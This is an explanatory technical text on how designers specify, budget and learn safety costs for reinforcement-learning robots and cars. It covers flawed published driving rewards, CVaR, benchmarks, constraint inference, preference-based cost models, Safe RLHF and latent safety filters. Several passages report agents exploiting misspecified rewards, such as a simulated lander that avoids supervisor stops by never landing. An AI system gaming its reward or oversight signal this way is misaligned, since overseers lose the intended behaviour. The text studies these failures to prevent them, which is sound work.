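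### The price of a collision

A designer who includes the right events still has to decide how bad they are. Suppose a car earns 1 for every kilometre and loses 100 for every collision, and standing still earns 0. If the car has $q$ collisions per kilometre, its expected reward per kilometre is

$$1-100q,$$

which is positive whenever $q$ is below 1 in 100. The reward therefore ranks driving above standing still for any car that crashes less than once per 100 kilometres. At that limit, someone who drives 15,000 kilometres a year would have 150 collisions a year.

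A collision penalty of 100 can be too small even when the reward is only 1 per kilometre, because the agent earns the reward far more often than it collides. The penalty would have to be 100,000 for driving to be worthwhile only below one collision per 100,000 kilometres.

### Driving rewards published from 2017 to 2020

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, applied this kind of test to published reward functions. They collected 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving. Thirteen were all the papers they had found at leading robotics and machine-learning venues when the survey began, and the other six came from respected venues that focus more on driving. They arbitrarily chose ten for close study. Only one of the ten fully specified its learning problem, so they asked the papers' authors for the missing details.

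Nine of the ten reward functions could be used to compare a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Seven of those nine gave the car that crashes a higher score. The reward function published with CARLA, a driving simulator, gives a car 1 point for every metre of progress. According to Knox and colleagues, it measures damage from 0 to 1 and gives it a weight of 0.00002. They estimate that on a 1-kilometre route, the car that crashes scores 501 and the parked car scores 0.

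For the other two reward functions, Knox and colleagues computed an indifference point. This is the probability $p$ of a successful trip at which driving and staying parked have the same expected score:

$$G_{\text{parked}}=p\,G_{\text{success}}+(1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}.$$

At that point, there are $p/(1-p)$ successful trips for every crash, and the trip that ends in the crash adds half a route. The distance per collision is therefore

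$$\Big(\frac{p}{1-p}+0.5\Big)\times\text{route length}.$$

The most risk-averse of the nine reward functions is from LeTS-Drive, a 2019 method for driving through crowds. It subtracts 0.1 for every tenth of a second, 0.1 for every acceleration, and $1000(v^2+0.5)$ for a collision at speed $v$. On an assumed route of 40 metres, a successful trip scores about −31, a car that stays parked until the two-minute time limit scores −120, and a crash halfway scores about −2,342. (The published crash score is −515.71, but the published formula and value of $p$ both imply −2,342.) The indifference point is a success rate of 0.962, or about 25 successful trips per crash, which gives 1.02 kilometres per collision. The other reward function had an indifference point of only 0.11 kilometres per collision.

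Knox and colleagues estimated the crash rate of drunk US drivers aged 16 and 17 by multiplying that age group's rate of police-reported crashes by 37. Under the LeTS-Drive reward, driving would score higher than staying parked even for a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as these drunk teenagers.

The factor of 2,000 is rough. Knox and colleagues had to assume route lengths, speeds and driving behaviour for many of the papers, and they call the human figures very rough bounds. The assumed collision speed in the LeTS-Drive calculation is 1.35 m/s, about walking pace, and many bumps at that speed would never appear in police records. Crowded junctions also present more chances of a collision per kilometre than ordinary roads.

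The result also depends on how the parked car is scored. Knox and colleagues penalize it for running out of time, although the original method does not treat the time limit as the end of a run. For a highway-driving paper, they instead assumed that a car could score 0 by not driving. With that assumption, the LeTS-Drive reward would give a parked car a higher score than even a perfect trip.

The comparison between a parked car and a certain crash is more robust because it uses no human data. Seven reward functions failed it. Knox and colleagues say real-world safety standards should not apply to one of them, which was for a racing video game, but the other six failures are harder to excuse.

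A high collision penalty can stop an agent from learning to drive, which is a practical reason to set it low. Suppose the penalty in the per-kilometre example were 100,000, and a beginner crashed once per kilometre. Driving would score −99,999 per kilometre, so the agent would learn to stay parked and would never improve. Knox and colleagues acknowledge this problem but suggest starting from a reasonably good policy, or starting with a low penalty and raising it to its true value as the agent improves. They mainly object to treating the low value as the definition of good driving.

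All eight groups in the survey that described how they designed their reward had adjusted it by trial and error until the trained car behaved well enough. A reward tuned this way may work for only one learning algorithm, one length of training or one set of roads.

Thirteen of the 19 reward functions also encouraged behaviour that usually accompanies good driving, such as keeping to the centre of the lane or not changing lanes. A penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving erratically. Another of the reward functions gives a car points for keeping its distance from other vehicles, which is meant to encourage safety. On an empty road the car gains 7.5 points per second this way, so in under seven seconds it gains enough to offset the 50-point penalty for a collision.

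The journal version of *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2023) added a comparison of the ten rewards with a list of concerns that included progress, time, collisions, traffic law, fuel, wear, passenger experience and effects on people outside the car. In the researchers' subjective judgement, every reward left out at least one of these concerns.

They also propose expressing everything in money, so that the designer doesn't have to invent exchange rates. The US Department of Transportation valued the prevention of one death at 11.6 million dollars in 2020. If a kilometre of driving is worth one dollar, a collision penalty of 100 is equivalent to 100 dollars, even if the collision kills someone. Prices would make such errors easier to see, though traffic law and passengers' fear would still be hard to price.

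### Driving rewards since then

The study describes rewards from 2017 to 2020, but later work still sets collision penalties by hand. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) covers refinements such as penalties that rise with the collision's speed or damage. It also reports that none of the standards it reviews, including ISO 26262 on the safety of vehicle electronics, defines safety in a form that a designer could turn into a reward.

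*Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) gives the car 25 points for arriving and subtracts 10 for hitting another vehicle, 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, and 15 for leaving the road. If a parked car scores 0, these terms alone favour driving as long as fewer than 62.5% of trips end with hitting a pedestrian. The intersection study adds 100 for arrival and subtracts 50 for a collision, so the same calculation gives 67%. Both rewards contain other terms, and a separate cost constraint can limit collisions more strictly. Without such a constraint, the reward values would determine how much risk the car should accept.

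Better hand-written rewards reduce collisions. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) tested several versions of a driving reward in simulated traffic. At the higher traffic density, cars collided in about 62% of runs with two partial versions and in 38.8% with the complete risk-aware version. A 38.8% collision rate is still far too high for a real road, though the figures don't show how much of it comes from the reward and how much from imperfect learning.

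### Budgets and rare disasters

With a constrained decision process, the designer has to choose a limit on harm instead of a penalty for it. The limit can be looser than it looks, since 0.01 spills per trip allows two spills a day for a robot that makes 200 trips a day. If several harms share one limit, the designer also has to decide how many broken cups count as much as one scald.

The right limit can vary within a single run. Wachi and colleagues mention a speed limit that changes along a road, so different steps need different thresholds.

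Most budgets limit only the expected cost. Suppose one policy has a cost of 25 in every episode. Another has no cost in 99 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 2,500 in the remaining one. Both have an expected cost of 25, so both meet a budget of 25.

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, distinguishes between them. It is the average cost over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of episodes, and a designer can compute it as

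$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C)=\min_\eta\Big\{\eta+\frac1\alpha\,\mathbb E\big[\max(0,\,C-\eta)\big]\Big\},$$

where $C$ is the cost of an episode. The minimum occurs where $\eta$ is the cost at which the worst fraction begins. For the worst 1% of episodes, the first policy has a CVaR of 25 (with $\eta=25$) and the second has a CVaR of $0+100\times25=2{,}500$ (with $\eta=0$). For the worst 10%, the values are 25 and 250. For all episodes together, CVaR is just the expected cost, and both values are 25.

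The designer now has to choose $\alpha$, and CVaR still averages the costs within the fraction it covers. A third policy with a cost of 250,000 in one episode out of 10,000 has the same expected cost (25) and 1% CVaR (2,500) as the second. A designer who cares about the difference has to look at a smaller fraction, which requires more data, because a test of 10,000 episodes provides only 100 relevant ones even for the worst 1%.

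According to Li and colleagues, costs in safe reinforcement learning are mostly heavy-tailed, so very large totals are more common than they would be under a symmetric bell curve. They attribute this to cascades, in which one violation often leads to others. For example, a robot that has hit one obstacle is more likely to be in a dangerous position afterwards. A cost estimate that assumes a symmetric distribution can therefore be too low, and a policy that exceeds its budget can appear to satisfy it.

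### What benchmark scores leave out

Benchmarks for safe reinforcement learning supply a cost function with each task, so researchers can compare algorithms without writing their own. CRAX, which Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, built to run on graphics processors, is a recent example. It has eight simulated tasks at three levels of difficulty, with costs for entering hazards, speeding, rising too high, touching the floor with the wrong foot and leaving a permitted area. Each cost formula leaves something out:

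| Task | What has a cost | What has no extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Push a block to a goal | The agent touches or enters a hazard | The block passes through a hazard |
| Walk or run below a speed limit | Each step above the limit | Exceeding the limit by more |
| Move under a low ceiling | The body's centre of mass rises above a set height | The head rises higher while the centre of mass stays low |
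| Walk along a path with hazard zones | A foot enters a zone, with the cost rising as the square of the depth; a fall | A foot lands just outside a zone |
| Walk with some feet raised | A restricted foot touches the floor | The foot lands harder |

These simplifications are reasonable in a benchmark, but they limit what we can conclude from a good score. A robot that learned the pushing task could ram a trolley into people without penalty, as long as the robot itself didn't touch anyone.

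The limits also have little to do with harm. In the speed task, the easiest limit is the speed an unconstrained robot of the same type reaches, and the hardest is half that. A human-shaped robot's limits therefore range from 1.41 down to 0.71 m/s, and a four-legged robot's from 2.62 down to 1.31 m/s. The ratios make the tasks progressively harder, but they don't indicate what speed would injure someone.

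Tomilin and colleagues call a policy safe if its average cost over 128 test episodes is below 25. If each step above the speed limit adds 1 to the cost, this allows the human-shaped robot about 0.4 seconds of speeding per episode and the four-legged one 1.25 seconds, because their time steps have different lengths. A policy can also count as safe despite rare disasters. If episodes last 1,000 steps, a policy that spends three whole episodes in a hazard and has no cost in the other 125 averages 23.4, which is below the threshold. And if a disaster occurs in one episode out of 100, there is a 28% chance that none will occur in 128 test episodes.

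On two of the eight tasks at the easiest level, an algorithm that ignores costs still stays within the cost limit, so a safe result on these tasks is no evidence that a safety method works.

Final scores also leave out what happened during training. Tomilin and colleagues therefore measured how far four safe-learning algorithms exceeded the budget $d$ during training. If $C(t)$ is the average episode cost of the policy after $t$ training steps, their measure over a period from $T_0$ to $T_1$ is

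$$\frac{1}{d\,(T_1-T_0)}\int_{T_0}^{T_1}\max\big(C(t)-d,\,0\big)\,dt.$$

A value of 1 means the cost exceeded the budget by 25 on average. In the easiest version of the speed task with the humanoid robot, all four algorithms met the budget at the end, but three had exceeded it during training, and one of those, P3O, had a value above 1. P3O also earned the highest reward among safe policies on more tasks than any other algorithm, so a ranking by final reward would favour the method that exceeded the budget most during training.

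A high score on CRAX shows that an algorithm can keep the average of a given cost below a set limit by the end of training. CRAX doesn't test whether anyone can write a suitable cost function for a real kitchen or road, because it gives every agent the correct cost at every step.

### Where hand-written functions suffice

People can inspect hand-written functions, which is a large advantage. Knox and colleagues found flaws in driving rewards with a few lines of arithmetic, without training a driving policy. An engineer who finds that a penalty is too low can raise it and repeat the calculation.

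Hand-written risk functions also work well when the hazard is simple and a sensor measures it directly, such as motor torque, temperature, the water level in a tank or the boundary of a fenced area. Tomilin and colleagues argue that an explicit limit on such hazards is easier to write than a reward that balances danger against speed. Their results with a Lagrangian method support this. The method stayed within the budget on 96% of tasks, averaged over the three levels, although it often earned little reward. When they reduced the budget from 25 to 15, the method still stayed within it, but its reward fell by much more than it rose when they increased the budget to 35.

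Some rules concern the order of events. For example, a robot should let go of a glass only after it rests on a table. Wachi and colleagues point out that formal languages such as temporal logic can express constraints that are awkward to write as numbers. Even with the rule written this way, the robot still needs a reliable way to detect that the glass is resting on the table.

A cautious rule can also replace a precise one. A robot that can't measure how full a mug is could limit its acceleration to 1 m/s² for every mug. In a mug with a radius of 4 centimetres, the tea would then rise by about 4 millimetres, which leaves some room for sloshing if the tea starts 1 centimetre below the rim. Moving the mug 2 metres from rest to rest would take 2.8 seconds, compared with 1.8 seconds at 2.5 m/s². This delay is small, and the robot doesn't have to measure the tea.

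A cautious rule prevents more useful actions when the same action is harmless in one situation and dangerous in another. A robot that must keep a knife a metre away from people can't help someone chop vegetables, but with a limit of 20 centimetres it could hold the blade near a toddler who is about to reach for it.

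## Can the risk function be learned from people?

Someone who can't write a cost function for kitchen knives can still carry a knife safely, say which of two recorded runs looked more dangerous, or press a stop button when a robot swings a blade towards a child. Researchers have built methods that learn a cost function from such demonstrations, comparisons and interventions, so that nobody has to choose the distances and weights by hand.

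### Inferring constraints from demonstrations

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning infers what is forbidden from what an expert avoids. Avoidance alone is weak evidence, since an expert never visits most states. It is stronger evidence when passing through the state would have earned the expert more reward. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual procedure as a loop. The agent finds the best policy under the constraints inferred so far. If its route differs from the expert's, the algorithm forbids a state that the agent entered and the expert did not, and the agent tries again.

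Suppose a robot has to cross a room divided into five columns and three rows, from the left end of the middle row to the right end, and loses 1 point per step. Cells A, B and C lie in that order between start and goal. The straight route takes four steps. The expert instead goes up, along the top row and back down, which takes six steps and loses 2 more points. If the expert is competent and wants points, at least one of A, B and C must be forbidden.

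An early method by Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, looks for the constraint that makes the demonstration most probable. Under a set of forbidden cells $F$, it assumes that the expert takes a permitted route $\tau$ with probability

$$P(\tau\mid F)=\frac{e^{r(\tau)}}{\sum_{\tau'\text{ permitted by }F}e^{r(\tau')}},$$

where $r(\tau)$ is the route's total reward. Better routes are more likely, but the expert need not be perfect.

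When nothing is forbidden, the robot has 32 routes of up to six steps, and the demonstrated route has a probability of 2.6%. The following table shows how this changes.

| Forbidden cells | Routes left | Probability of the demonstrated route |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32 | 2.6% |
| B | 8 | 12.5% |
| A (or C) | 6 | 16.7% |
| A and C | 2 | 50% |
| A, B and C | 2 | 50% |

Scobee and Sastry's algorithm adds constraints one at a time, choosing the one that most raises the probability of the demonstrations. Here it would forbid A or C first and could then forbid the other. If it does, and the real hazard is a puddle on B, it has forbidden two dry cells but still permits B, because forbidding B no longer changes the probability.

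More varied demonstrations would help. An expert who avoids only B will sometimes cross A, and one such run shows that A is permitted. But demonstrations can't show whether a cell is permitted if the expert has no reason to enter it.

### Several constraints fit the same data

In their survey, Liu and colleagues describe learning constraints from demonstrations as ill-posed, because different constraints can explain the same demonstrations equally well. The data also favour strict constraints. Forbidding every cell the expert did not visit gives the demonstrated route a probability of 100%, but a robot under that constraint could only copy the expert.

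Most methods therefore add a preference for small constraints. This makes sense statistically but is awkward for safety, because a place stays permitted unless forbidding it helps to explain the expert's behaviour. For example, if a room has an open stairwell in a corner that no good route passes, the robot learns nothing about the stairwell and has no reason to keep away from it when the next task puts the goal beside it.

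One response is to keep several candidate constraints. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) proposes VICRL, which estimates a probability distribution over constraints instead of a single one. *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Li and Liu, 2024) defines a set of feasible constraints and chooses where to collect data to reduce errors in the estimated cost efficiently. Neither approach can reveal a hazard that does not affect the expert's behaviour.

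The probability formula also shows why early methods needed to know both the reward and the dynamics. The numerator requires the reward of the demonstrated route, and the denominator sums over every route the expert could have taken, so the algorithm has to know where each action leads. These methods therefore needed a dynamics model before they could learn the risk function. Without the reward, the algorithm could not rule out that the expert took the detour because the top row passes a charging point. Without the dynamics, it could not rule out that a thick rug in the middle row slows the wheels and makes the longer route quicker. Either possibility would explain the detour even if nothing were forbidden.

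Later methods relax this requirement. Some allow for randomness in the dynamics, and others replace the equations with trial and error. But an agent that learns by trial and error has to try the routes the expert avoided. In the example, its first attempt goes straight through the puddle. The agent therefore needs a simulator to try these routes without causing harm.

The assumption that the reward is known has been harder to drop. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) still makes it, and so does *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025), which learns a barrier function. CoCoRL, by Lindner and co-workers, is an exception. It uses the fact that a mixture of safe policies is safe on average. If two demonstrated policies each have an expected cost below the budget, an agent that picks one of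 them at random for each run also has an expected cost below the budget, whatever the cost function is. The agent can then choose the best mixture for a new task, but only from the policies people have demonstrated.

If a state is a place where people get hurt, a learned constraint against entering it transfers better to new environments than a learned penalty. An algorithm could learn either one, since the reward to which the penalty would be added is often assumed. In the survey's example, a short route worth 10 passes through a certain state, and a longer route worth 9 avoids it. An expert always takes the longer route. A penalty of 1.5 on the state explains this, because it lowers the short route's value to 8.5. If the longer route's value falls to 8 in a new building, an agent with the learned penalty takes the short route through the state, while an agent that learned a constraint still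 avoids it.

### Learning from 40 demonstrations

Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, do not try to recover the constraint. Their algorithm, SafeQIL, trains a classifier $\phi(s)$ to estimate the probability that a state resembles the demonstrated ones. The agent then learns from a mixture of the task reward $r$ and a penalty for unfamiliar states, roughly

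$$\phi(s)\,r+(1-\phi(s))\log\phi(s).$$

With a task reward of 1, a state is worth 0.89 if $\phi=0.9$, 0.15 if $\phi=0.5$, and −1.97 if $\phi=0.1$. SafeQIL also discourages the agent from valuing an action in an unfamiliar state above the demonstrated action in the most similar familiar state, so that large rewards in unfamiliar states don't attract it. The penalty applies to individual states, so the agent can still earn reward by returning to familiar ones.

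People used a keyboard to record 40 demonstrations for each of four simulated tasks, and none of the demonstrations had any cost. Papadopoulos and Vouros then trained each method three times with different random seeds and tested it on 40 episodes. The table gives the average reward and cost per episode.

| Task | People | No constraint | VICRL | SafeQIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal among obstacles | 11.4 / 0 | 27.5 / 49 | 21.9 / 63 | 5.3 / 34 |
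| Circle inside a boundary | 24.3 / 0 | 58.8 / 392 | 26.3 / 5 | 27.1 / 29 |
| Press the right button | 14.1 / 0 | 19.5 / 299 | −14.1 / 35 | −3.8 / 70 |
| Push an object to a goal | 7.5 / 0 | 1.5 / 245 | −9.1 / 56 | −0.6 / 57 |

SafeQIL reduced cost by 30% to about 92% compared with the unconstrained agent, but earned much less reward. Its total reward was negative on the button and pushing tasks, so it made no useful progress on them on average. VICRL did very well on the circle task, where the constraint is a simple boundary, but failed on the two tasks that involve handling objects. Results also varied widely between seeds. For example, SafeQIL's cost on the button task was 70 with a standard deviation of 73.

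People earned more reward than SafeQIL on three of the four tasks and had no cost on any of them. Forty demonstrations contain enough information to show that the tasks can be done safely, but SafeQIL recovered only part of that information.

### Comparing two runs

Demonstrations require someone who can do the task. Comparing two runs takes less skill, since an annotator only has to watch them and say which was safer. The standard way to learn from such answers is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If $\hat C(\tau)$ is the learned total cost of run $\tau$, the model gives the probability that an annotator prefers run 1 as

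$$P(\tau_1\succ\tau_2)=\sigma\big(\hat C(\tau_2)-\hat C(\tau_1)\big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

If two runs have learned costs of 1 and 3, the model assigns an 88% probability to the annotator preferring the lower-cost run. Training minimises $-\log P$ for the annotator's answer. This loss is 0.13 if the annotator prefers the lower-cost run and 2.13 if not, so answers that the model rated unlikely change the costs most. Because the total $\hat C$ is a sum over steps, the algorithm can learn a cost for each step from judgements of whole runs.

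Comparisons fix only the differences between runs. Adding 10 to every learned cost leaves every probability unchanged, so comparisons alone can't show where the limit lies. Annotators therefore also label each run as safe or unsafe. The model treats this label as a comparison with an imaginary run exactly at the limit, whose learned cost is set to zero:

$$P(\tau\text{ is safe})=\sigma(-\hat C(\tau)).$$

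Safe runs should then have negative learned costs and unsafe runs positive ones. Li and colleagues point out that this is not enough for a budget on expected cost, because a budget depends on the size of the costs as well as their order.

Suppose the true budget is an average cost of 20 per run. Nine runs out of ten cost 10 each, and in the tenth a robot hits one obstacle and bounces into others, for a cost of 150. The average is 24, so the policy exceeds the budget. Now suppose the learned model uses a limit of 0 and assigns −1 to each safe run and 3 to the unsafe one. These values rank and label all ten runs correctly, but their average is −0.6, so the policy appears to be within the limit. The unsafe run would need a learned cost above 9 for the average to exceed 0.

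At a learned cost of 3, the model already assigns the run a 95% probability of being unsafe. Raising the cost further barely reduces the loss, so training does little to push it higher. Li and colleagues argue that standard Bradley-Terry models therefore produce roughly symmetric cost distributions and miss the heavy tail of the true costs.

### The dead zone

Their method, PbCRL, changes the loss for unsafe runs. Instead of asking for a learned cost above zero, it asks for one above a positive number $\delta$:

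$$-\log\sigma\big(\hat C(\tau)-\delta\big).$$

The interval between 0 and $\delta$ is the dead zone. At a learned cost of 3 with $\delta=1$, training pushes the cost up about two and a half times as strongly as it would without the dead zone. Li and colleagues prove that, from the same starting point and with the same learning rate, an unsafe run always ends with a higher learned cost than it would without the dead zone.

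The proof shows that the tail gets heavier, but not that its weight is correct. If $\delta$ raised the unsafe run in the example from 3 to 4, the average would still be below zero. The designer has to choose $\delta$. On a navigation task with a cost budget of 20, the trained policy's true cost was 28.1 with no dead zone, 18.5 with $\delta=1$ and 16.5 with $\delta=2$, while reward fell modestly.

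PbCRL also adjusts $\delta$ during policy training to bring the share of runs that the model classifies as unsafe closer to the share that annotators label unsafe. In the ten-run example both shares are 10%, so this adjustment would not detect the error in the average. The loss also includes a term that spreads the learned costs apart, because a policy learns slowly when all its options look about equally dangerous.

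The experiments are nevertheless favourable. Li and colleagues compared PbCRL with a standard Bradley-Terry model and with an agent that received the true cost, using five seeds. On six robot tasks, PbCRL's average cost was within the budget every time, while the standard model exceeded it on five. These are the three navigation tasks, with reward and true cost:

| Task | Budget | True cost given | PbCRL | Standard Bradley-Terry |
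|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 20 | 23.5 / 20.7 | 23.4 / 18.5 | 24.3 / 27.0 |
| Push | 35 | 4.8 / 36.2 | 3.2 / 34.9 | 4.1 / 41.9 |
| Button | 40 | 9.0 / 38.3 | 8.7 / 37.5 | 9.0 / 50.8 |

The usual test of a cost model, how often it predicts annotators' labels correctly, would not have revealed this difference. On the button task, the standard model was correct 82% of the time and PbCRL's model 80%, yet the policy trained with the standard model exceeded its budget by more than a quarter. A team that checks only this accuracy may not notice that its model underestimates danger.

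A cost model also needs new labels as the policy changes. When Li and colleagues trained the cost model on recorded runs alone, the policy's cost was 22.7 on the goal task and 37.5 on the pushing task, both over budget. Adding labels for runs from the new policy lowered the costs to the values in the table, presumably because the policy had moved into situations that the recorded runs did not cover.

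A program, not a person, labelled all of these robot runs. It answered 20,000 queries per task using the true cost function and the true budget. A person who took ten seconds per query would need about 56 hours per task. The experiments therefore show that comparisons can recover a cost function that already exists in code, but they did not test whether people's answers are consistent enough to define one.

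PbCRL was also tested with random errors in the labels. On the goal task, its distribution of costs was still closer to the true one than the standard model's when 10% of the labels were wrong, but slightly further away when 30% were wrong. On a driving task, the two methods were about equally close at all error rates. People's errors, however, are unlikely to be random. If annotators consistently overlook a blade that passes behind someone's back, adding more annotators will not correct the mistake.

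### Separate cost models for language models

People have supplied such labels in large numbers mainly for language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two answers to the same prompt, a Bradley-Terry model turns the comparisons into a reward, and the language model trains on that reward. A single comparison mixes different concerns. If one answer explains clearly how to pick a neighbour's lock and the other refuses, the annotator has to weigh usefulness against harm, and annotators will weigh them differently.

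In Safe RLHF (Dai et al., 2023), annotators judge separately which answer is more helpful and which is more harmless. The helpfulness judgements train a reward model, and the harmlessness judgements train a cost model. The language model then maximises the reward while a Lagrangian penalty keeps the expected cost below a limit. This limit determines the trade-off between helpfulness and harm, which would otherwise be implicit in the annotators' choices.

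Text generation also needs no learned dynamics model, since the next state is the text so far plus the next piece of text. These dynamics don't include what a reader does with the answer, which the cost model covers only as far as annotators can foresee it.

Li and colleagues repeated the approach with Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model, and Safe RLHF's human-labelled data. They used another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to judge the results. PPO, a standard algorithm without a separate constraint, won 60.7% of comparisons on harmlessness and 72.5% on helpfulness. Safe RLHF won 76.5% and 79.4%, and PbCRL won 82.1% and 80.7%. Separating the cost model seems to have improved both measures, and the dead zone seems to have improved harmlessness a little more. Li and colleagues call this test preliminary, and results for a model of this size may not carry over to much larger ones.

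Razin and co-workers found in 2025 that accuracy is a poor guide to how useful a learned reward model is. If the scores vary too little between answers, training is slow even when the model ranks the answers correctly. PbCRL's spreading term is meant to address this problem.

Both methods limit only the expected cost, so a language model can stay within the limit even if one answer in ten is harmful.

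### Emergency stops

A supervisor's press of a robot's stop button gives even less information than a comparison, because it shows that something was wrong but not what the robot should have done. The obvious method trains the agent to avoid stops by giving it a reward of −1 for each stop and 0 otherwise.

*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) shows how learning from a supervisor's interventions can fail. In a simulated Moon landing, the supervisor stops the craft if it descends too fast near the ground. A craft trained with RLIF, a 2024 method that learns only from these stops, avoids them by staying away from the ground, so it never lands. Landing gently and never landing both avoid stops, so the data don't favour one over the other.

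Their own method, RIFT, also uses a prior policy $\pi_0$, which might come from imitating recorded runs. The prior policy need not be good, but it should contain some idea of the task. RIFT maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\big(-\phi(s_t,a_t)-\omega\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}[\pi(s_t)\,\|\,\pi_0(s_t)]\big)\Big],$$

where $\phi$ is now the probability of a stop, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the new policy departs from the prior one, and $\omega$ is a small weight.

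For a single decision, the best policy is proportional to $\pi_0(a)\,e^{-\phi(a)/\omega}$. Suppose the prior policy lands fast with probability 0.6, lands gently with probability 0.3 and flies away with probability 0.1, and the supervisor always stops fast landings. With $\omega=0.1$, fast landings almost disappear and the other two outcomes keep their 3:1 ratio, so the craft lands gently about 75% of the time. A method that only avoids stops and otherwise keeps its choices as varied as possible would split evenly between landing gently and flying away.

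Pronovost and colleagues tested both methods on the landing task and two simulated walking or running tasks. When the supervisor stopped every slightly inferior action, avoiding stops was enough and RLIF did well. With more tolerant supervisors, RLIF performed worse, while RIFT still improved on the prior policy. RIFT also handled stops that arrived several steps late, whereas RLIF did worse with them. However, RIFT barely changed the result when the prior policy had been trained only to avoid stops and had a success rate of nearly 50%, so its benefit depends on the prior policy.

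The supervisor in these experiments was a program with access to an optimal policy, and the paper leaves tests with people to future work. People may stop a robot on one occasion and allow the same behaviour on another. *GAINS* (2026) addresses this inconsistency by estimating the range of outcomes that may follow each action and choosing actions based on the worse outcomes in that range. In simulation and on two real robotic systems, it reduced unsafe exploration compared with earlier methods that learn from interventions.

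An agent that learns from a person's stops also learns from that person's knowledge of the dynamics. Pronovost and colleagues note that an action may be unacceptable even if nobody stops it, because it leads to states where a stop is unavoidable. The failure set and the unsafe set differ in the same way. A supervisor who presses the button 45 metres before a wall has judged how well the car brakes as well as how bad a crash would be. If the supervisor does not know the road is wet, or reacts slowly, the stop comes too late and the agent learns that the last few metres before it were acceptable.

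### Rules in ordinary language

People can also state a rule, such as "don't carry hot drinks over a child". A language model, or a vision-language model that reads both images and text, could apply the rule to each recorded step and label the violations. An algorithm could then train a cost function on those labels as it would on a person's. People would have little labelling to do, and the rule could include exceptions that are hard to express in terms of distance or speed.

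This is difficult because dangerous steps are rare. Suppose one step in 1,000 breaks the rule, and a model labels every violation correctly but wrongly flags 1% of harmless steps. Out of 1,000 steps, it flags about 11, of which 10 are harmless. A cost function trained on those labels would make the robot too cautious. If the model missed violations instead, the cost function would learn to treat them as safe. Someone still has to check a sample of the labels that includes enough real violations to reveal the misses.

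### Harms that people do not recognise

All these sources of information are limited because people can label only the harms they recognise. Suppose a kitchen robot cuts raw chicken and then salad on the same board. If the people involved have never heard of cross-contamination, an annotator comparing videos may prefer this run because it is quicker, a supervisor will not press the button, and nobody will write a rule against it.

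The objection applies less to demonstrations, because an expert can avoid a harm without being able to name it. Papadopoulos and Vouros note that in many settings experts can't express the constraints they follow. A cook who washes the chopping board out of habit demonstrates the right behaviour even without knowing about bacteria. Demonstrations help only where people already behave safely, which is more likely for old hazards than for new ones.

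A designer can also treat unfamiliar situations as dangerous, as SafeQIL does. This approach needs no labels of harm, so it can discourage a behaviour that nobody has recognised as harmful. However, in the results above, SafeQIL often gave up most of the reward and still had a substantial cost. The method also depends on what the robot senses. If its cameras can't distinguish a clean board from a contaminated one, both look equally familiar.

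Some harms become visible later. If several people fall ill after eating the salad, someone can label those runs as unsafe, and a method that learns from whole runs can look for the steps they have in common. This could work for frequent and mild harms. For rare or fatal harms, the labels are too few and arrive too late.

Where none of these applies, the objection is correct. If two kitchens produce identical demonstrations, comparisons, stops and rules, but an action is harmless in one and deadly in the other, no algorithm that learns only from those data can tell them apart. A hand-written cost function has the same problem, because its designer can't penalize a harm that nobody has thought of.

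## Can dynamics and risk both be learned from camera images?

Many harms that are hard to put into a formula are easy to recognise in a picture. Nobody has a good formula for how sweets slide about in an open bag or how close they are to spilling, but anyone can see when there are sweets on the table. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) use this to learn the dynamics from how the images in camera recordings change, and the risk function from labels on those images. They call the result a latent safety filter, after the latent state, a list of numbers into which a neural network compresses the images.

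### How a latent safety filter works

Engineers first record a robot's movements and train a world model on the recordings. The world model's encoder turns the current images into a latent state $z$, and its transition model predicts the next latent state from $z$ and a proposed action. The engineers don't have to specify where the objects are or how they move.

A person then labels the recorded images that show a failure. The engineers train a classifier $\ell(z)$ on these labels, and it takes the place of the margin function. It should be positive for safe images and negative for failures, so training minimises

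$$\frac{1}{N_{\text{safe}}}\sum_{\text{safe}}\max(0,\ \delta-\ell(z))+\frac{1}{N_{\text{fail}}}\sum_{\text{failed}}\max(0,\ \delta+\ell(z)).$$

An image adds nothing to this sum once its score is on the correct side of zero by at least $\delta$. Training therefore does little to make the classifier score a near miss lower than a bag lying flat on the table.

The labels cover only the failure set, but a spill may be unavoidable while every sweet is still inside the bag, for example if the arm has just jerked it upwards. To find the unsafe set, Nakamura and colleagues solve the discounted safety equation with $\ell$ as the margin and the transition model as the dynamics. The latent state has 544 numbers in their car experiment and about 98,000 on a real arm, far too many for a grid, so they use reinforcement learning to estimate the value $V$ from simulated runs inside the world model. In the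 car experiment, each run starts from a recorded image and lasts only 25 steps, which keeps the predictions close to the data. The same training produces a safety policy, which chooses the action with the highest predicted value.

While the robot runs, the filter predicts the next state under the proposed action. If that state's value is above a threshold, the robot executes the action. Otherwise, the safety policy takes over.

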